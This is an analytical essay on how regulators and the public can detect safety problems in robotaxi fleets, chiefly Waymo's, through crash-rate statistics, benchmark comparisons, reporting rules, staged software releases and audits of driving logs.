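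Oversight also has to notice when a fleet gets worse. Suppose that a software change raises some kind of event by 20%, and that an analyst already knows the old rate. Let $E$ be the number of events expected at that rate. The analyst needs

$$0.2E=1.645\sqrt{E}+0.84\sqrt{1.2E}.$$

The left side is the number of extra events. The first term on the right limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the second gives the analyst an 80% chance of noticing a real rise. The solution is about 165 expected events. The time needed to collect them depends on which type of event the analyst counts.

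| Event | Old rate | Miles needed | Time at 4 million miles a week | Time at 20 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, at the US average | 1.10 per 100 million miles | 15 billion | 72 years | 14 years |
| Injury crashes, at Waymo's rate | 0.67 per million miles | 246 million | 14 months | 12 weeks |
| A violation once per 100,000 miles | 10 per million miles | 16.5 million | 4 weeks | 6 days |

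The last column may soon apply. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a report that the company wants a fleet five times its present size within 14 months. Faults would show up sooner in a larger fleet, but they would also recur more often. A violation that takes eight weeks to correct would happen 320 times at today's mileage and 1,600 times at five times the mileage.

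The four-week figure in the bottom row also depends on every violation being recorded. If police and bystanders report one in 100, the first report would arrive after two or three weeks on average, but detecting a 20% rise in violations would take nearly eight years. Public reporting can therefore reveal a habit without showing whether it is becoming more common, and only the company has the fuller count.

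Kalra and Paddock have been criticised for treating the car as a black box with no history. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, a researcher who had reworked the problem with colleagues pointed out that nobody builds such a vehicle without abundant precautions, and preferred to ask how much driving adds to the confidence engineers already have. This approach is more realistic and can justify more confidence from fewer miles, but the result depends heavily on how much confidence the engineers could justify at the start. It is therefore of little help to a regulator who distrusts the company's safety case.

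### How Waymo's crash rate compares with human drivers'

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, *Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025) is the newest peer-reviewed comparison. It is part of Waymo's own research and covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It compares crash rates across 11 crash types with human rates drawn from police reports and state mileage data. According to Waymo's summary, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, regardless of fault.

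Waymo has since applied the same methods to the 271.3 million miles. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. There were about three crashes in that last group, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, also found a large difference between Waymo's crash rate and that of human drivers. Companies must report minor scrapes that ordinary drivers would not, so the researchers read the accounts of 977 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, disregarding the cars' expensive sensors and company branding. They excluded incidents on private property and those in which a human was driving. Over about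 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. No one died in the Waymo crashes, but at the human rate there would have been only about one fatal crash over that distance.

The size of the benefit depends a good deal on the benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo compares its 0.67 injury crashes per million miles with 6.71 for human drivers, a 90% reduction. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate there at 1.27. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported injury crashes, which would raise 1.27 to about 1.9. Against that rate, Waymo's reduction would be 64%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography. Waymo weights the human rate towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. Waymo's weighting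 is reasonable, since dense streets are more dangerous for everyone, but the 90% figure depends heavily on it.

Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because they have no passengers to hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined were empty. Someone was or may have been hurt in 19% of the crashes with an empty car, compared with 45% when the car was occupied. If every car had been occupied and the 45% share had applied to all the crashes, the reduction in such crashes would have been roughly 66% instead of 75%. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the severity of crashes across all driverless fleets and found that empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent advantage over human drivers. Waymo replies that its figures include people outside the car, and that airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard. Airbag deployments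 fell by as much as injuries did, so empty cars can explain only part of the result.

The studies also draw criticism for comparing the cars with the human average, which includes drivers who are drunk, angry or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues write that a crash rate below this average does not by itself make a fleet "safe". Waymo would like to compare its cars with attentive, sober drivers too, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. These studies have no comparable result for Waymo's competitors because only Waymo publishes detailed mileage.

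In September 2026 Waymo called the data "unequivocal", although it concedes on its methodology page that no perfect comparison is available. The direction of the result is hard to dispute, because two research groups with different methods and interests found that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers on city streets.

### How a bad habit fits into a good average

Suppose a fleet with Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles starts making a new illegal manoeuvre once per 100,000 miles, and one manoeuvre in 1,000 injures somebody. This adds 0.01 injury crashes per million miles, so the fleet still has 82% fewer than human drivers. Its cars make the illegal manoeuvre 40 times a week, and the first injury comes after 25 weeks on average.

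Waymo's real faults had even less effect on its average. Nobody was hurt when its cars passed school buses, so those events added nothing to the injury count. The fault involving closed freeway lanes could not have affected the comparison, because Waymo limits it to surface streets, as do Teoh and colleagues.

A running total also conceals recent changes. Waymo had driven about 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, so the next three months accounted for only 19% of the total at the end of June. If the injury rate had risen by a fifth in those months, the published reduction would have fallen by less than one percentage point. Waymo says it does not divide its results by software release because smaller samples have less statistical power, which is true. As a result, the best public evidence cannot show whether last month's software made the fleet more dangerous. Waymo also publishes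 the individual crashes behind the totals, so outsiders can at least calculate rates for shorter periods.

### Open violations and small changes

Ordinary oversight is most likely to catch dangerous driving when a car openly breaks a rule. Anyone can recognise a car passing a school bus with its stop arm out, and the law on this is fairly clear. Austin's bus cameras captured what would otherwise have taken hundreds of attentive witnesses to see. A district without cameras would have had to rely on bus drivers and parents.

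Even an obvious violation can go unreported when the people who see it work for the company. Tesla employed workers to label objects in video from cars using its driver assistance, and they had no duty to tell a regulator what they saw. Former labellers told Reuters, in remarks that Senators Markey and Blumenthal cited, that they had seen cars nearly hit children, pass a school bus with its stop arm extended and fail to pull over for emergency vehicles.

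A planner that follows the car ahead slightly too closely is much harder to catch. No single trip looks alarming, passengers may welcome the shorter journey, and an officer has nothing definite to record. The extra risk shows up only in crash statistics, and at the present mileage it takes 14 months to establish a 20% rise in injuries. By then the company will have replaced the software many times, and the analyst will not know which version caused the rise. Fleet growth could cut the wait to 12 weeks, but that is still long enough for several updates. The public can do little to detect this kind of change, so oversight depends almost entirely on the company's own measurements.

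### Risk passed to cyclists and drivers behind

A planner can protect its passengers, or reduce the number of crashes it is blamed for, by shifting risk onto other people. It may brake so sharply that the driver behind has no time to react, or move too close to a cyclist to keep away from a lorry. Averages by crash type offer some evidence on whether this happens. The table uses Waymo's figures for injury crashes over 271.3 million miles.

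| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| One vehicle hits the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Rear-end crashes account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 17% of those expected from human drivers. In most of them, another vehicle hits the robotaxi. Teoh and colleagues counted 13 two-vehicle crashes of this kind, and only two in which the Waymo hit the car in front. Jang found the same imbalance among driverless fleets generally. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle, while for human drivers the two were equally common.

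Teoh and colleagues found that, per mile, the automated cars were hit from behind 40% less often than human-driven ones, although with so few cases the true figure could lie anywhere between 65% less and 3% more. The cars' advantage over human drivers is much smaller for getting hit than for hitting others, and abrupt braking could explain part of that difference. Jang found that automated cars were stationary at the moment of impact less often than human-driven ones, 52% of the time against 65%. This is only weak evidence against abrupt braking, since a car that is still braking hard when someone hits it is not yet stationary.

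Cruise's cars had a braking problem, and oversight found it. After complaints and several rear-end collisions, NHTSA investigated whether the cars braked hard without good reason. The agency closed the case in August 2024, after Cruise recalled the software to correct the problem, according to the California State Assembly paper. The problem came to light because it caused collisions that Cruise had to report. Near misses, in which the driver behind braked in time or swerved into the next lane without hitting anything, would have left no record.

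The evidence makes a broad shift of risk onto cyclists unlikely. Waymo reports 86% fewer injuries to cyclists, whereas Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 19% higher than for human drivers. Waymo's larger sample is better evidence. The higher rate comes from just three crashes, and the range of uncertainty runs from 62% fewer crashes to more than three times as many. Companies must also report very minor contact with cyclists, which would rarely reach the police if a person were driving.

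Ordinary oversight could still miss a narrower dangerous optimisation. To match the police data, Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its vehicle. The comparison therefore leaves out a cyclist who swerves away from a robotaxi and falls or hits another car. Federal rules may require a report if someone alleges that the robotaxi contributed, but the cyclist would have to know whom to tell.

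### Dangerous routes

Routing software can create danger even when the car drives perfectly. It may send traffic past a school at drop-off time to save a minute, or choose an unprotected left turn over a longer route with traffic lights. Nobody on the pavement can see this, because each car is legally on a public road. A witness would have to know which other routes the software had compared, and crash reports do not include them.

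The choice of road affects crash risk. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, and the company's researchers found large differences within cities too. Crash rates also tend to be higher late at night.

The usual comparison with human drivers can't reveal a bad choice of route. In an example with invented numbers, a robotaxi can take a 3-mile main road where human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles, or a 2.5-mile short cut past a school where they have 6. The robotaxi has 80% fewer crashes than human drivers on either route, so the comparison gives the same result for both, even though the short cut leads to more injury crashes per trip.

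| | Main road | Short cut |
|---|---|---|
| Human injury crashes per million trips | 12 | 15 |
| Robotaxi injury crashes per million trips | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Reduction against human drivers on the same route | 80% | 80% |

The router's short cut raises the risk of the trip by 25%, but the published reduction stays at 80%. Weighting the human benchmark towards the places where the robotaxis drive has the same effect across a city. If the router sends more cars through dangerous districts, the benchmark rises with the fleet's crash rate. The weighting is suitable for judging how well the car drives, but not where the company sends it. Neither Waymo nor Teoh and colleagues tested whether other routes would have been safer.

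Injury rates per mile also omit the danger of unnecessary driving. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in the state carry no passenger. If a robotaxi drives two miles for every mile of a trip that someone would otherwise have made in their own car, an 82% lower injury rate per mile becomes a 64% reduction per trip. That is still a large benefit, and taxis with human drivers also drive empty between fares. But a dispatcher that sends empty cars to circle near a school adds risk that better driving can reduce but not eliminate.

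Outsiders could already investigate some of this. Waymo publishes the number of miles its cars drive in each cell of a map grid, and crash counts for human drivers in the same cells. A researcher could check whether the fleet's mileage is shifting towards dangerous areas. To judge an individual route choice, the researcher would also need to know the alternative routes, the time of day and the minutes saved, and only the company has that data. A city could ask the company for a simpler figure, such as the number of trips that passed a school at opening time when another route would have taken less than two minutes longer.

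### From a report to a working repair

Once a report reaches the company, the cause is easiest to find when part of the system has malfunctioned. In October 2021 a test car belonging to Pony.ai, another robotaxi developer, hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. The DMV quickly withdrew the company's permit. Investigators found that a tiny rounding difference had made the software treat the car's location as wrong. The driving system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Pony.ai corrected the code, and NHTSA accepted the repair for the three affected vehicles.

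A bad trade-off is harder to find than a malfunction, because every component may be working as designed. Waymo found one in the school bus case because its engineers had been counting a specific event, and because the change between good and bad behaviour coincided with a single release. The freeway case had no such clear change. In its filing with NHTSA, Waymo left open whether the cause was wrong priorities or failed recognition, and its cars entered closed lanes again after the repair.

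Outside investigators start with poorer material. Nearly all the federal crash narratives that Teoh and colleagues read contained some redaction, and companies had blacked out a few entirely. Jang used a language model to classify 2,450 incidents from these company-written narratives. The location of the damage showed that the automated car had hit the other party in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these from the text. Some narratives also omitted injuries, airbag deployments or police attendance that the company had reported elsewhere on the form. A reader who relied on the narratives would get too favourable a picture of the cars.

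Companies have a strong motive to correct dramatic faults. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes, Uber's in Tempe and Cruise's in San Francisco, were enough to damage public confidence and end both programmes. Companies also know that the public is nervous. In a 2026 poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, 81% of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars. But a shorter following distance or a poor choice of route does not make a story that would harm a company's reputation. Since companies also pay for only part of the harm they cause, they have the least incentive to fix these hidden behaviours.

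It is often easy to measure whether a repair worked. The rule of three applies to violations too. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars received about one citation linked to the school bus fault per 1.5 million miles. At that rate, 4.5 million miles without a citation, just over a week of term-time driving, would be good evidence of an improvement. Showing a 90% improvement would take 45 million miles without a citation, or about 11 weeks.

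Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March 2026. By early November its cars had driven roughly 80 million miles during school weeks, which by this arithmetic suggests that citations fell by well over 90%. The drop would be less impressive if much of the new mileage was in places where school buses don't have cameras. Citations also leave out passes that nobody cited, which NHTSA counts.

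### Finding faults sooner

Near misses are the most obvious early warning, since a fleet has many more of them than crashes. California now requires companies to report hard braking. An event counts if the car slows by at least 3 m/s, or nearly 7 mph, and brakes at more than 5 m/s² for half a second or longer, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher. The company must report where it happened and what kind of object caused the braking.

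The rule applies only to vehicles with a test permit, so a company can stop reporting hard stops once its cars carry the public under a deployment permit. It also leaves out slower streets, and nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined happened where the limit was 25 mph or less. Nor would it catch a car that passes a stopped school bus without braking. If officials treated a low number of hard stops as a sign of safety, developers could reach it by making their cars brake later or more gently, which may be the wrong choice when a child is ahead. The number is most useful as a reason to review the video.

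California now also requires companies with either kind of permit to report their total mileage along with their crashes. The DMV can therefore calculate a crash rate for every fleet in the state, which NHTSA can't do nationally.

Engineers can find a fault before the software reaches the road by replaying recordings of past trips through the old and new versions and comparing the results. This method works well for stopped school buses. The recording contains the bus, its lights and its arm, so engineers can check whether the new version tries to leave before the arm folds in. If it stays put in 3,000 recorded encounters, they can be 95% confident that it would leave too early in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters of that kind. Lane changes and merges are harder to test because the other cars in a recording can't respond to a robotaxi that now behaves differently. For those, engineers need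 a simulator with realistic drivers.

Waymo researchers tested how the company's software handles emergencies by simulating fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with the software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations cover moments when a collision is about to happen, so they don't test whether a car will pull away too early while waiting behind a school bus. The August 2025 software presumably passed Waymo's release review, which suggests that the release tests did not include enough long waits behind school buses or did not count leaving early as a failure.

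Releasing software in stages limits the damage from whatever the tests miss. If a new version goes first to 5% of a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week, those cars cover 100,000 miles. A violation that occurs on average once every 100,000 miles then has a 63% chance of appearing in the first week and a 98% chance within four. By then there would probably have been only a handful of violations, compared with dozens if the whole fleet had received the update. Comparing the old and new software is fairest if the company assigns the new version to cars at random, because both versions then face the same weather, traffic and school timetable.

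Waymo already releases software in stages, but its experience shows that it must also know what to count. According to its filing with NHTSA, the software that mishandled school buses was in use for about four weeks before the company deployed it broadly, and no one recognised a warning in that time. Citations were too rare to help much. At one per 1.5 million miles, 5% of the fleet would have taken 15 weeks on average to receive its first. Automatically counting every time a car drove off from behind an extended stop arm might have caught the change while most cars still had the old software.

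Independent access to driving logs would let someone else do that counting. California allows limited access. After a police notice, the DMV can request video, the car's speed and acceleration, its distance from anything in its path, and the steering and braking commands it used. These records show in detail what the car did, but not which alternatives the planner rejected or why. The DMV can request them only for an event that an officer happened to see.

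A more useful power would let an auditor run the same few searches on the logs of each company's whole fleet every three months. For example, the auditor could search for cars pulling away from stopped school buses, entering coned-off lanes or passing schools at opening time. The auditor would need only the counts and a sample of videos, so the company could keep its software secret and its passengers' identities private. A large fleet would record enough of these events within weeks to give a reliable rate. The searches would still miss a bus that the car had failed to recognise, so the auditor would also need some outside records, such as the footage from Austin's buses.
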